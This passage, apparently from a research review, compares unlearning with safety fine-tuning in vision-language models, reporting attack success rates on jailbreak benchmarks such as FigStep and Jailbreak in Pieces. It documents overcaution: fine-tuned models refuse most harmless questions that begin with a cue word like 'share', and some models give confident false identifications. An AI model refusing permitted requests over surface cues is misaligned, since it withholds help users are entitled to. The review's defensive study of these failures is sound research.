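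Here $S$ is the set of positions without content words, $a_t$ is the token at position $t$, $\tilde x$ is the masked text and $\tilde I$ is the blank picture. A grammar tagger and a list of about 150 function words determine which words are masked. As the paper describes the rule, any word outside the list counts as content, so the model would train mostly on words like "the" and "with".

The total loss adds a retain loss on harmless examples:

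$$L = \alpha L_{\text{retain}} + \beta L_{\text{forget}} + \lambda L_{\text{practice}}$$

With SPAR, LLaVA-1.5-7B reached an ASR of 0% and an answer quality of 7.07, almost the same as the original model's 7.17. It refused 2.2% of the probes. Its VizWiz score was 37.90, compared with 31.69 after RMU alone.

This is a large improvement, but the test favours SPAR because the probes reuse the skeletons of unsafe answers, and SPAR's practice exercise trains the model on the ordinary words in those same kinds of answers. Performance on other harmless requests near the forget set may recover less.

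The result also depends on the settings.

| SPAR on LLaVA-1.5-7B | ASR | Answer quality on probes |
|---|---|---|
| Main settings (α = 600, β = 1) | 0% | 7.07 |
| Lower retain weight (α = 200) | 0% | 3.24 |
| Higher retain weight (α = 1,800) | 66.7% | 7.26 |
| Lower forget weight (β = 0.5) | 73.2% | 7.09 |
| Filter directions from the model in training | 70.8% | 7.15 |
| Real pictures in the practice exercise | 70.9% | 7.08 |

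At the main settings, the retain weight was 600 times the forget weight. At a ratio of 200, answer quality fell by half, and at 1,200, the model forgot nothing. A developer therefore has to get this ratio right to within a factor of two or three.

The frozen reference model is essential. You et al. think that without it, training can move harmful content into the filtered directions, where the forget loss no longer affects it. Using real pictures in the practice exercise probably fails because the exercise then strengthens the link between harmful pictures and text that the forget loss is meant to weaken.

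### Why SPAR made another model less safe

On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, SPAR raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 17% to 80.33%. The model answered far more unsafe requests, even though its answers to the probes were as good as before. You et al. varied the number of directions in the filter to find the cause.

| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | ASR | Answer quality on probes |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.0% | 7.19 |
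| RMU alone | 0% | 1.19 |
| SPAR without the filter | 18.7% | 6.78 |
| SPAR, one direction | 43.0% | 6.98 |
| SPAR, two directions | 80.3% | 7.16 |

The paper gives two possible reasons for the failure. Qwen's vectors have 2,048 numbers, half as many as LLaVA's, which may make ordinary patterns and harmful content harder to separate. Qwen also had stronger safety training, and the filter may have mistaken Qwen's refusals for an ordinary pattern and shielded them from the forget loss.

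The table supports the idea that the filter protects harmful content on Qwen, since the attack success rate (ASR) rises with each added direction. But the filter can't be the only problem, because without it the ASR was still slightly above the original model's, even though the forget weight was twice as high as in RMU alone. The explanation about refusals is also puzzling, because shielding refusals from the forget loss should preserve them and keep the ASR low.

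The practice exercise may be part of the cause. It trains the model on the ordinary words of unsafe answers, which could teach it to begin such answers instead of refusing. When the forget loss works, it may cancel this effect, but nothing cancels it once the filter weakens the loss. The failed settings on LLaVA fit this explanation, because each left the ASR above the original 65%. You et al. did not test the filter without the practice exercise, so this explanation is a guess.

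KL minimisation did almost no damage to Qwen's answers, which scored 7.13 for quality, but it failed to remove the unsafe content, and the attack success rate rose to 24.8%. No method in the study both removed the unsafe content and preserved answer quality on this model.

### Damage to things that look alike

The probes used by You et al. mainly test patterns in text. The researchers suggest that unlearning pictures of weapons could also make a model worse at recognising tools or sports equipment, but they did not test this.

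*SGPVT* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar effect with people, fictional characters and a dog breed. For each target, GPT-4 listed related people or things, such as a politician's family and opponents. The researchers collected 100 pictures of each and kept those that the original model recognised at least half the time.

They then made the model forget Joe Biden. The more similar another subject's CLIP vectors were to Biden's, the more often the model failed to recognise that subject. Donald Trump and Nancy Pelosi were among the most similar subjects, and Hello Kitty and Picasso were among the least. The comparison covers only seven subjects and one target, so the exact shape of the relationship is uncertain.

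The next table gives results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which scored 58.2 on general benchmarks before unlearning. "SGPVT" is the researchers' own method.

| Target | Related subjects recognised before | After gradient ascent | After SGPVT | General score after gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | 93.1% | 18.8% | 27.4% | 57.2 |
| Taylor Swift | 97.8% | 54.4% | 63.2% | 58.0 |
| Joe Biden | 98.5% | 68.5% | 75.5% | 55.9 |
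| Harry Potter | 97.9% | 24.6% | 34.5% | 56.6 |
| Naruto Uzumaki | 40.6% | 15.6% | 18.5% | 57.2 |
| Schnauzer | 82.1% | 63.7% | 65.3% | 58.1 |

After unlearning Trump, the model recognised fewer than a fifth of the pictures of related people, yet its general score fell by only one point. On the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B, gradient ascent on the same target lowered recognition of related people only from 91.9% to 86.0%, so damage to one model does not reliably predict damage to another.

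Some failures were confident mistakes. After unlearning Biden with NPO, the model identified a photo of Nancy Pelosi as Hillary Clinton and added that Clinton had been president from 1993 to 2001. A user would have more trouble spotting this error than a refusal.

SGPVT stands for "self-generated proximal visual tokens". The method protects neighbours without a list of them, by creating artificial ones from pictures of the target. It first finds the picture vectors to which the model pays most attention when asked for the target's name. It then rotates each of these vectors by an angle $\theta$ towards a random direction at right angles to it:

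$$\tilde v = \hat v\cos\theta + \hat n\sin\theta$$

Here $\hat v$ is the original vector and $\hat n$ is the random direction, both scaled to length 1. The cosine similarity between $\hat v$ and $\tilde v$ is $\cos\theta$, so the researchers can choose how close each artificial neighbour is. For example, a similarity of 0.8 requires a rotation of about 37 degrees.

During training, the similarity moves back and forth between almost 1 and a lower limit, the target's average similarity to 100 unrelated pictures. Gradient ascent makes the model forget the target, while a KL loss keeps its answers for the artificial neighbours close to the original model's.

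SGPVT preserved related subjects better than all the other methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B, but it recovered only 9% to 23% of what gradient ascent had destroyed. A random rotation may produce a vector that doesn't correspond to any real person or object, so protecting that vector may do little to preserve related subjects.

The protection could also fail with longer training. In one series of tests with SGPVT, recognition of related subjects fell from 72.1% after 15 steps to 0.5% after 30, while the general score fell only from 56.2 to 47.9.

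### Predicting the damage

Some damage may be unavoidable. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* proves that, under certain assumptions, unlearning requires a minimum change to the weights. If a score for the unwanted knowledge has to fall by $\gamma$, and it can change by at most $K$ for each unit of change in the weights, then the weights have to move by at least $\gamma/K$.

The proof also assumes that moving a distance $d$ lowers a score for harmless knowledge by at least $\mu d^2/2 - \varepsilon_0 d$. The constant $\mu$ sets how fast the harm grows, and $\varepsilon_0$ limits how much a small change could improve the model. If $\varepsilon_0$ is less than $\mu\gamma/2K$, the harmless score must fall by at least

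$$\frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2} - \frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K} > 0$$

When $\varepsilon_0$ is close to zero, forgetting twice as much quadruples the minimum damage. But the proof relies on what the researchers call a strong assumption, that any large enough change to the weights does harm, whatever its direction. The result does not apply if the weights can change in a way that removes only the unwanted knowledge.

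When researchers have just added facts to a model by fine-tuning, they can remove them without damaging its earlier abilities by restoring the earlier weights. Tests on invented people, such as TOFU, use facts added this way, so they may make precise unlearning look easier than it is.

A developer may be able to predict where damage will occur. In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) made text-only models forget 100 different sets of Wikipedia passages and measured the effect on other passages. After gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 9.3 percentage points for the forgotten passages, 3.6 for other passages on the same topic and 2.9 for passages on unrelated topics. Testing only passages on the same topic would therefore have missed much of the unintended damage.

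They then trained simple statistical models to predict the damage before any unlearning. The most useful inputs measured how the forget passages related to the test passages, including their similarity in meaning and vocabulary. For gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B, the best predictor explained about 71% of the variation in damage for a topic it had not been trained on. A developer could use these predictions to decide which harmless examples to test and which to add to the retain set. For images, the CLIP similarity that Li, Zhang and colleagues measured might serve the same purpose.

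## How does unlearning compare with safety fine-tuning?

The usual way to stop a model from explaining how to make a poisonous gas is safety fine-tuning, which teaches the model to refuse by training it on unsafe requests paired with safe answers. In a direct comparison on LLaVA-1.5, fine-tuning blocked slightly more unsafe requests than unlearning and did a little less damage to general abilities. But it made the model refuse many harmless questions, sometimes because of a single word. Other researchers have since reduced such refusals by improving the training data, without unlearning.

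### A safe answer or no answer

Safety fine-tuning makes a safe answer to each unsafe request more likely. NPO and RMU instead push the model away from the unsafe answer without specifying what it should produce in its place.

In the cupboard example, a fine-tuned model would probably answer the first user with an apology like those in its training data. A model unlearned with NPO would give whichever answer was next most likely. A model unlearned with RMU would give whatever output its later layers computed from the scrambled vectors.

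During safety fine-tuning, a model easily learns to refuse, and it also easily learns any cue that predicts when it should. If many unsafe requests in the training data share a phrase, the model can react to the phrase and ignore the danger. This is a spurious correlation, because the phrase predicts the right answer in the training data but is not the reason for it. In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues argue that unlearning avoids the problem because it does not train the model on safe answers that could become linked to a cue.

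| Method | What training provides for an unsafe request | What the loss does |
|---|---|---|
| Safety fine-tuning | A safe answer | Makes it more likely |
| PO | A refusal | Makes it more likely |
| DPO | A better and a worse answer | Favours the better one over the worse |
| NPO | The unsafe answer | Makes it less likely |
| RMU | Unsafe text | Scrambles its vectors at one layer |

The first two rows are almost the same. Most papers count PO as unlearning, but it trains the model to refuse. The version that You and colleagues used is safety fine-tuning in its simplest form, with refusals taken from four "I don't know" templates and no term in the loss for harmless examples.

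*DualOptim+* (2026) describes safety alignment as "a specialized unlearning task". Its experiment on Llama-3-8B, a text-only model, uses 2,000 safety instructions as the forget set and 20,000 ordinary instructions as the retain set. DPO lies between safety fine-tuning and unlearning, since the unlearning method NPO is DPO without the preferred answer.

We can therefore tell little from a method's name about how it will behave. In the SafeEraser experiments, LLaVA-1.5-7B refused every forget-set question after PO, even when the picture was harmless. Chen, Yao and colleagues attribute this same fault to safety fine-tuning.

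### VLGuard and SPA-VL

VLGuard was the first public dataset for safety fine-tuning of vision-language models. Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, built its training set from 977 harmful and 1,023 harmless pictures. Each harmful picture comes with one request and an answer explaining why the content is unsafe, while each harmless picture comes with two requests, one safe and one unsafe. GPT-4 wrote the requests and answers.

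Pairing a harmless picture with both a safe and an unsafe request stops the model from judging by the picture alone, so it has to use the text, as intended. But it can then also learn any incidental differences in wording between GPT-4's safe and unsafe requests.

Zong and colleagues used VLGuard in two ways. Mixed fine-tuning adds it to the model's original training data, and for LLaVA-1.5 it made up 0.3% of the total. Post-hoc fine-tuning trains the finished model further on VLGuard and 5,000 ordinary examples, and this took less than an hour on two graphics processors. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 87.5% of the unsafe requests about harmless pictures before fine-tuning and 0.9% after either method.

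The 5,000 ordinary examples kept the model from refusing many harmless questions. The original model answered 91.2% of the harmless text questions in XSTest, which only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. After fine-tuning on VLGuard alone, it answered 41.6%. With the ordinary examples added, it answered 80.8%.

Zong and colleagues also tested whether the model could reject harmful content in categories it wasn't trained on. They fine-tuned it on 500 pictures without any privacy-related examples, and it still rejected all the harmful privacy-related pictures in the test. They see this as a promising sign of generalisation. The model may have learned to recognise harm, or harmful requests in different categories may share the same wording.

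The other dataset, *SPA-VL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), is much larger and contains preferences. Each of its 100,788 examples has a picture, a question, a preferred answer and a rejected one. The answers came from 12 models, and GPT-4V chose between them for harmlessness and helpfulness. An automatic classifier still flagged 11.7% of the preferred answers in the training set as unsafe, compared with 42.2% of the rejected ones.

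### Refusing because of one word

Chen, Yao and colleagues counted the opening words of the requests in VLGuard. Only unsafe requests began with "share", and "can" was also closely tied to refusals. They then reworded harmless test questions to begin with "share" and tried them on versions of LLaVA-1.5 trained on VLGuard through fine-tuning or unlearning.

The table shows how often LLaVA-1.5-7B refused harmless questions before and after this change.

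| LLaVA-1.5-7B | VLGuard questions | SPA-VL questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.36% → 0.36% | 14.72% → 9.81% |
| Mixed fine-tuning | 4.48% → 91.76% | 68.68% → 98.87% |
| Post-hoc fine-tuning | 2.69% → 90.83% | 60.38% → 100% |
| NPO | 2.51% → 11.69% | 16.60% → 17.36% |
| RMU | 1.25% → 7.56% | 18.11% → 19.24% |

VLGuard has 558 harmless test questions. After mixed fine-tuning, the model refused about 25 of them as originally worded and about 512 when they began with "share". After RMU, it refused about 7 and about 42, respectively. In the 13B model, starting the questions with "share" raised the refusal rate from 4.84% to 92.63% after mixed fine-tuning and from 1.61% to 9.36% after RMU.

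One of the reworded questions was "Share the drink type in the image". When the researchers hid the word "share", the fine-tuned model became less likely to refuse. Adding noise to the picture, blurring it or altering its colours had little effect. The model still refused about 91% of the reworded questions, so the cue for refusing was in the text.

A small rewording also made unsafe requests succeed more often. The attack success rate rose from 0.23% to 24.66% for the model trained with mixed fine-tuning, but only from 1.29% to 5.06% for the model trained with RMU.

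Few people begin a question with "share", so an ordinary user would meet this fault far less often than 91.76% of the time. "Can" is a far more common opening, and the second user of the cupboard photo might well ask, "Can you tell me which of these I must never mix?" The study did not measure refusals for that opening.

The results on SPA-VL are more worrying because they don't depend on rewording. The mixed model, which was trained on VLGuard, refused 68.68% of the harmless SPA-VL questions, compared with 14.72% for the original model and 18.11% after RMU. Some of these refusals may have been reasonable, because Zhang, Chen and colleagues found SPA-VL's pictures by searching for categories of harm, and many of the questions in their helpfulness test ask for an opinion.

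Training on SPA-VL also creates a shortcut, but with a different trigger word. Chen, Yao and colleagues tested a LLaVA-1.5-7B model trained on 30,000 SPA-VL examples with reinforcement learning. Starting harmless questions with this very common word raised the model's refusal rate from about 39% to 79%. The trigger seems to depend on the dataset, so a developer could look for it by counting words before training.

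The paper's abstract states that unlearning cuts unnecessary rejections by over 84.20%. That figure is the percentage-point gap between mixed fine-tuning and RMU on the reworded VLGuard questions. With the original wording, the gap is 3.2 points.

### What the refusal rate leaves out

The comparison may make RMU look better than it is. The unlearned model gave irrelevant answers to unsafe requests 94% of the time and refused them less than 5% of the time. If RMU had also linked "share" with danger, the model would probably have given irrelevant answers to harmless questions that began with that word. The study would have missed this problem because it counted only refusals on harmless questions. It does include one good answer from the RMU model to a question beginning with "share", but one example isn't enough to rule out this problem.

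NPO is a fairer test because the model trained with it refused 51% of the unsafe requests. If that model had treated nine out of ten "share" questions as unsafe, it should have refused nearly half of them, but it refused 11.69%. NPO therefore seems to have relied less on the opening word than fine-tuning did.

A model trained without safe answers may still rely on such cues. Gradient difference and KL minimisation don't supply safe answers either, yet in the SafeEraser experiments both left LLaVA-1.5-7B unable to answer any forget-set question properly when the picture was harmless. Each training example is in effect labelled by whether it belongs to the forget set or the retain set, so the model can learn any wording that separates the two.

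### Where fine-tuning did better

Mixed fine-tuning had a lower attack success rate (ASR) than both unlearning methods on all four safety benchmarks when the unsafe requests kept their original wording. The benchmarks include MM-SafetyBench, which pairs harmful questions with related pictures, and FigStep, which puts the harmful part of a request into the picture as text.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Original | Mixed fine-tuning | NPO | RMU |
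|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, VLGuard | 64.25% | 0.23% | 2.49% | 1.29% |
| ASR, SPA-VL | 46.42% | 14.34% | 18.49% | 17.73% |
| ASR, MM-SafetyBench | 48.81% | 0.60% | 4.76% | 2.98% |
| ASR, FigStep | 62.00% | 0.00% | 6.00% | 4.00% |
| Accuracy, VQAv2 | 78.53% | 78.23% | 77.34% | 77.04% |
| Accuracy, TextVQA | 58.23% | 57.80% | 57.80% | 56.89% |
| Accuracy, ScienceQA | 69.51% | 68.27% | 68.02% | 67.68% |
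| Accuracy, VizWiz | 50.07% | 52.94% | 50.21% | 50.01% |

The differences in safety are small. On VLGuard's 442 harmful test pictures, the fine-tuned model gave one unsafe answer and the RMU model gave about six. On SPA-VL's 265 harmful questions, they gave 38 and 47. Either gap could be partly chance, but the fine-tuned model gave fewer unsafe answers on both tests.

RMU lowered the VQAv2 score by about 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 points for mixed fine-tuning. The unlearned model also scored below the fine-tuned one on the other three general tests. Chen, Yao and colleagues consider this a minor loss and think the gain in robustness far outweighs it. That judgement depends on how often users' wording differs from the training data. It will differ often in practice, which favours unlearning, but the robustness tests changed only the opening word.

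With a tenth of the unsafe examples, the RMU model refused 1.97% of the reworded harmless questions instead of 7.56%, but it also gave more unsafe answers.

### Is an irrelevant answer safe?

An irrelevant answer withholds dangerous information from a user who asks for it, so in that narrow sense it is safe. A refusal is more useful, however, because it tells the user that the model won't answer. A refusal to someone who asks about self-harm could also include a helpline number, whereas an irrelevant answer would only confuse them. People whose harmless questions resemble the forget set are even worse off, since they may not realise that the model has failed. An app can also detect a standard refusal and offer help, which is harder to do when the model produces fluent text on the wrong subject.

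The automatic judge is another reason for doubt, because its instructions did not include checking whether an answer was harmful. It could therefore count a vague answer with dangerous content as safe and a clear warning without a refusal as unsafe.

Other researchers treat irrelevant answers as failures. Ding, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models*, sort responses to unsafe requests into four groups: unsafe answers, safe answers with reasons, brief refusals, and irrelevant or incomplete responses. They count the last group as hallucinations and consider a lower share better. Most of the RMU model's responses would probably fall into this group.

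### Why RMU did so well here

RMU kept LLaVA-1.5-7B usable in this study but ruined its answers to You et al.'s knowledge-hole probes. The two experiments differed in several ways.

| | Chen, Yao and colleagues | You and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe examples | About 2,000 from VLGuard | 6,128 from SafeEraser |
| Harmless examples | LLaVA's own training data and VLGuard's harmless questions | Science questions from ScienceQA |
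| Loss on harmless examples | Distance between vectors, plus the ordinary training loss | Distance between average vectors |
| Learning rate with LoRA | 0.00001 | 0.00005 |
| Test on harmless requests | Refusal rate and accuracy on standard tests | Quality of written answers |

Differences between the tests alone could explain much of the contrast. The model that You and colleagues unlearned with RMU would also have looked good if judged only on refusals. Chen, Yao and colleagues did not rate written answers to harmless questions, so their model could have similar gaps in its knowledge.

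There are also two reasons to expect less damage in their model. LLaVA's own training data includes conversations and detailed descriptions, which give the model practice in writing long answers, whereas ScienceQA consists of multiple-choice questions. You and colleagues also deliberately kept ScienceQA well separated from the harmful content, while VLGuard's harmless questions are much closer to the unsafe ones because each shares its picture with an unsafe request.

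The loss on harmless examples may matter even more. You et al. averaged the token vectors of each text before comparing them with the original model's, so individual vectors can change a great deal without penalty as long as their average stays the same (as 1 and 3 have the same average as −4 and 8). The ordinary training loss would penalise such changes whenever they made the correct next word less likely.

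Running the probes on the models from *Safety Mirage* would show how much of the difference is real.

### Better answers to learn from

Ding and colleagues blame the needless refusals on the data rather than on fine-tuning itself. Most of the failed responses they examined from models fine-tuned on VLGuard began with "I'm sorry".

They also found that the presence of a picture, a cue unrelated to the opening word, can prompt refusals. They took requests from the safe half of MSSBench, which pairs each request with a safe and an unsafe situation, and replaced the pictures with a plain white image. After post-hoc fine-tuning on VLGuard, Qwen2-VL-7B refused 42.2% of these requests, compared with 17.6% when there was no picture. The gap was smaller on InternVL2.5-8B, which refused 48.7% with the white image and 38.0% without a picture, so the picture explains only part of that model's refusals.

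The first remedy was to rewrite VLGuard's answers while keeping the requests and pictures the same. For each of the 2,000 unsafe requests, a larger model, InternVL2.5-78B, explained why the request was dangerous and then gave a safe response.

The second remedy, MIRage, also changes the requests. Each of its roughly 4,000 unsafe training examples pairs a question with two pictures, and the danger may arise only when they are combined. The model learns to describe both pictures, work out the risk and then respond safely. The training data also includes a small set of 500 ordinary examples, meant to preserve the model's general abilities.

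The next table shows the accuracy of InternVL2.5-8B on MSSBench, where the model should help in safe situations and warn the user in unsafe ones. The last column is the mean of the other two.

| InternVL2.5-8B | Safe situations | Unsafe situations | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.7% | 3.0% | 51.3% |
| VLGuard | 63.3% | 60.3% | 61.8% |
| VLGuard, answers with reasons | 88.3% | 35.4% | 61.9% |
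| MIRage | 87.7% | 40.0% | 63.8% |
| MIRage, answers starting "I'm sorry" | 43.7% | 72.7% | 58.2% |

The last two rows are the clearest evidence that the form of the training answers matters. Both models were trained on the same requests and pictures, but the one whose training answers began with "I'm sorry" was right in only half as many safe situations as the other.

Yet the means barely differ. Answers with reasons made the VLGuard model far more helpful in safe situations, but it also missed more unsafe ones, by almost as much. It had become less cautious but hardly any better at telling safe situations from unsafe ones. The effect also varied between models. The same change of answers lowered the mean from 63.2% to 57.1% on Qwen2-VL-7B but raised it from 54.5% to 63.2% on MiMo-VL-7B-RL, a model that reasons before it answers.

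MSSBench may understate the benefit, because it marks some good answers as wrong. In one safe situation, the MIRage model gave tips on gripping a tennis racket and added advice about protective gear for the child in the picture. The benchmark counted this as a failure.

MIRage did better on other tests. On MOSSBench, a set of 300 harmless requests that tend to provoke refusals, the original InternVL2.5-8B refused 5.67%. Fine-tuning on VLGuard raised this to 87.33%, while MIRage raised it only to 20.33%. On SIUO, where a safe picture and a safe question can lead to an unsafe answer, MIRage raised the share of safe responses from 24.85% to 71.26%. The model's average over five general benchmarks also rose slightly, from 60.47% to 61.30%.

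This is a strong but incomplete reply to *Safety Mirage*. MIRage still more than tripled the refusals on MOSSBench. Ding and colleagues did not test whether changing the opening word would affect their model, and Chen, Yao and colleagues did not include MIRage or the rewritten VLGuard answers in their comparison. The two studies also used different main models. In Ding and colleagues' tests, LLaVA-1.5-13B was right in at least 95% of the safe MSSBench situations after fine-tuning on VLGuard, so it showed hardly any of the needless refusals they set out to fix.

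### Harmless examples for newer models

Needless refusals remain a problem for newer models. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) cites a result in which Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's refusal rate on MOSSBench rose from 21.0% to 95.0% after fine-tuning on VLGuard.

They had more success when the original model wrote the answers to the harmless examples. They gave it borderline but harmless requests, kept only its correct answers, and fine-tuned on these alongside refusals of harmful requests. This trains the model to answer, in its own words, the kind of request it might otherwise learn to refuse. For Qwen3-VL-8B, refusals on MOSSBench rose only from 15.3% to 24.7%. For VisionReasoner-7B, they rose from 2.3% to 13.0%.

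The two results for Qwen suggest that the choice of fine-tuning data can matter more than the choice between fine-tuning and unlearning. However, they are not strictly comparable, because they come from different studies and different versions of the model.

Refusals can also depend on the kind of output requested. Shayegani and colleagues studied requests for a location in an image, which the model gives as coordinates that a robot or another program can act on. When they trained Qwen3-VL-8B only on safety examples that called for a written answer, it refused 86.5% of harmful questions in one test but only 1.8% of the matching requests for coordinates, down from 9.7% before training. When the training data included both kinds of example, it refused more than 90% of the questions and more than 90% of the coordinate requests.

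As in *Safety Mirage*, the model learned to refuse requests based on their form rather than on whether their aim was harmful. But in this case, more varied fine-tuning data largely removed the weakness.

### Using both

The two approaches can be combined, because one loss can make an unsafe answer less likely and a safe answer more likely. Balaji and colleagues, for example, trained their three vision-language models with a forget term, a refusal term and a retain loss. The unlearning runs in *Safety Mirage* also include ordinary fine-tuning, but only on harmless examples, so the model is not trained to respond helpfully to unsafe requests. Adding answers with reasons, as in the rewritten VLGuard, might replace RMU's irrelevant text with useful warnings. It might also bring back the shortcuts, because the model would again have a safe answer to link to a cue.

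Unlearning content from a model that already has safety training can weaken that training. For example, KL minimisation and SPAR raised the attack success rate (ASR) of Qwen2.5-VL-3B. A developer whose model already refuses most unsafe requests therefore has less to gain from unlearning, and needs to check that the model still refuses those requests afterwards.

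## Does unlearning in text carry over to images, and the reverse?

Unlearning on text alone can stop a vision-language model from giving most unsafe answers about pictures. This carry-over, called cross-modal transfer, matters because unsafe text is much easier to collect than unsafe pictures with matching questions. Unlearning on pictures carries over to text less reliably. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, it left an attack success rate of 13.9% or 40.3% on text requests, depending on how the researchers counted.

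### Unlearning without pictures

In *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) tested whether unlearning on text alone would be enough. They trained only the language model inside LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B, using unsafe questions and answers from the text dataset PKU-SafeRLHF and ordinary questions from TruthfulQA. Their loss, which Balaji and colleagues later adopted, combined a forget term, a refusal term and a KL retain term.

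The comparison also included unlearning with pictures from FigStep, which contain harmful requests as written text. Two further models had ordinary safety fine-tuning, one on FigStep and one on JailbreakV, a more varied collection of attacks that combine pictures and text.

They tested all the models on two sets of image attacks. In Jailbreak in Pieces, much of the harm is in the image. For example, a question asks how to create the objects shown, which are drugs and pipes. The other set, miniJailbreakV, is a part of JailbreakV that they kept out of training. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) according to Llama Guard, an automatic judge.

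| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Text requests | Jailbreak in Pieces | miniJailbreakV | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 16.2% | 75.7% | 37.5% | – |
| Unlearning on text | 6.0% | 7.5% | 1.8% | 2.2 hours |
| Unlearning on FigStep | 11.1% | 28.5% | 21.0% | 14.7 hours |
| Fine-tuning on FigStep | 15.1% | 61.1% | 38.2% | 13.7 hours |
| Fine-tuning on JailbreakV | 9.8% | 7.9% | 6.8% | 14.3 hours |

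Text unlearning worked best on both image sets and took less than a sixth of the time that unlearning on FigStep did. On LLaVA-1.6-7B, it lowered the attack success rate from 54.9% to 2.1% on Jailbreak in Pieces and from 40.7% to 1.6% on miniJailbreakV.

Chakraborty and colleagues explain this by the models' design. The language model writes the answer whatever the input, so an update that makes it less likely to write a recipe for poison should work whether the user types the product names or uploads the cupboard photo. The same reasoning suggests that over-removal would carry over too, so training on text might stop the model from warning the second user about the photo. The study's general test, VQAv2, would probably not detect this. The model's score on it rose slightly, from 68.2 to 68.5.

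The researchers claim in their abstract that unlearning with pictures offers no potential benefits, but their experiment did not isolate the effect of the pictures. FigStep is small and contains only one style of attack, while the text set covers many kinds of harm. Against Jailbreak in Pieces, fine-tuning on the more varied JailbreakV did almost as well as text unlearning, so variety probably explains much of the difference. The researchers conclude that the range of harm in the data matters more than whether it includes pictures. They did not try unlearning on JailbreakV, which would have been a fairer comparison.

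### Three ways of joining a picture to text

Balaji and colleagues repeated the test on three models that connect the image encoder to the language model in different ways. They also tested whether unlearning in images carries over to text.

LLaVA-1.5-7B passes all 576 picture vectors to the language model along with the question. InstructBLIP-7B condenses the picture with a Q-Former, a network with 32 trained query vectors that each gather information from the whole picture, so the language model receives only 32 vectors. IDEFICS-9B adds picture information through extra attention layers between the language model's ordinary ones, rather than through the text sequence, and a trained gate controls how much these layers add.

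### Stronger from text to pictures

To test whether unlearning in text carries over to images, the researchers used 1,500 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF as the forget set and tested with 500 FigStep images. For the reverse, they used 1,500 examples from JailbreakV as the forget set and tested with 72 text requests they wrote themselves, covering 12 subjects in six styles, including direct requests, academic questions and scenes for a novel.

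A phrase check and a classifier each measured the attack success rate (ASR). The phrase check counts an attack as successful unless the answer contains one of 28 phrases typical of refusals, such as "I cannot". The classifier, a newer version of Llama Guard, counts an attack as successful only if it classifies the answer as unsafe.

| ASR before → after unlearning | Trained on text, tested on pictures: phrase check | Same: classifier | Trained on pictures, tested on text: phrase check | Same: classifier |
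|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 85.6% → 0.9% | 33.8% → 0.4% | 73.6% → 40.3% | 36.1% → 13.9% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 96.6% → 4.4% | 12.4% → 0% | 95.2% → 3.1% | 15.3% → 2.8% |
| IDEFICS-9B | 92.6% → 0% | 0.3% → 0% | 100% → 31.9% | 31.9% → 9.7% |

Unlearning in text carried over almost completely to images in all three models, but the reverse was true only of InstructBLIP. After unlearning with images, LLaVA complied with only 0.3% of attacks that included an image, by the phrase check, but 29 of its 72 answers to text requests still contained no refusal phrase, and the classifier judged ten of them unsafe.

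The two directions are hard to compare, however, because the tests differ in more than the type of input. FigStep tests only whether the model refuses requests written as words in an image, so it doesn't cover photos of objects, such as bottles under a sink. The text requests are also more varied and often subtler. One asks what materials mining companies need for controlled demolitions. A model could reasonably answer this in general terms, but the phrase check would count any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack. Some of the asymmetry may come from the text test being harder.

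Unlearning that transfers almost completely may still not remove the behaviour permanently, since Balaji and colleagues found that much of it could reappear when they presented the content in another form.

### Only changes to the language model carried over

Balaji and colleagues next tested which part of a model has to change for unlearning on pictures to affect text. They added LoRA matrices to one part at a time, or to the connecting part and the language model together, and left everything else fixed. In IDEFICS, the connecting part is the extra attention layers. The table gives the ASR as measured by the phrase check.

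| Part trained on pictures | LLaVA: pictures | LLaVA: text | InstructBLIP: pictures | InstructBLIP: text | IDEFICS: pictures | IDEFICS: text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 64.1% | 73.6% | 90.1% | 95.2% | 76.5% | 100% |
| Image encoder | 59.9% | 73.6% | 26.9% | 96.1% | 50.8% | 100% |
| Connecting part | 41.3% | 73.6% | 83.3% | 100% | 3.5% | 100% |
| Language model | 0.3% | 44.4% | 0.4% | 2.8% | 0% | 4.2% |
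| Connecting part and language model | 0.1% | 26.4% | 88.5% | 91.7% | 0% | 36.1% |

Training only the image encoder or only the connecting part never lowered the attack success rate (ASR) on text. In LLaVA, a question without a picture goes straight to the language model, so changes to the other two parts can't affect the answer, and the ASR stays at exactly 73.6%.

Testing a model only on images can be misleading. Training only the extra attention layers in IDEFICS lowered the attack success rate on images from 76.5% to 3.5%, but the model still never refused text requests.

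The paper explains the differences between the models by how closely they tie pictures to text. InstructBLIP passes everything about the picture through 32 vectors, which may force its language model to handle pictures and text in much the same way. LLaVA keeps hundreds of picture vectors, so its language model may have developed separate ways of handling pictures and text.

This is plausible, but the results vary too much to confirm it. When the researchers trained only the language model of IDEFICS, the ASR on text was 31.9% in one experiment and 4.2% in another with the same data. The lower figure would put IDEFICS level with InstructBLIP. The paper also states that training the connecting part along with the language model makes no difference for InstructBLIP, but in its results the ASR on text is 91.7% when both are trained and 2.8% when only the language model is trained.

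### CrossInf

CrossInf, the researchers' remedy for incomplete transfer, trains only the parts of the language model that seem to matter for both kinds of input. It divides the model into blocks, each a single weight matrix in one layer, and scores each one.

To calculate the scores, CrossInf needs the forget set and a small number of unsafe examples of the other kind, such as text requests if the forget set has pictures. It runs both through the model and records two numbers for each example and block, the sizes of the gradients for the LoRA matrices $A$ and $B$. These numbers form the rows of $G_f$ for the forget set and $G_{\text{cross}}$ for the other examples. The score $S_b$ of a block $b$ is

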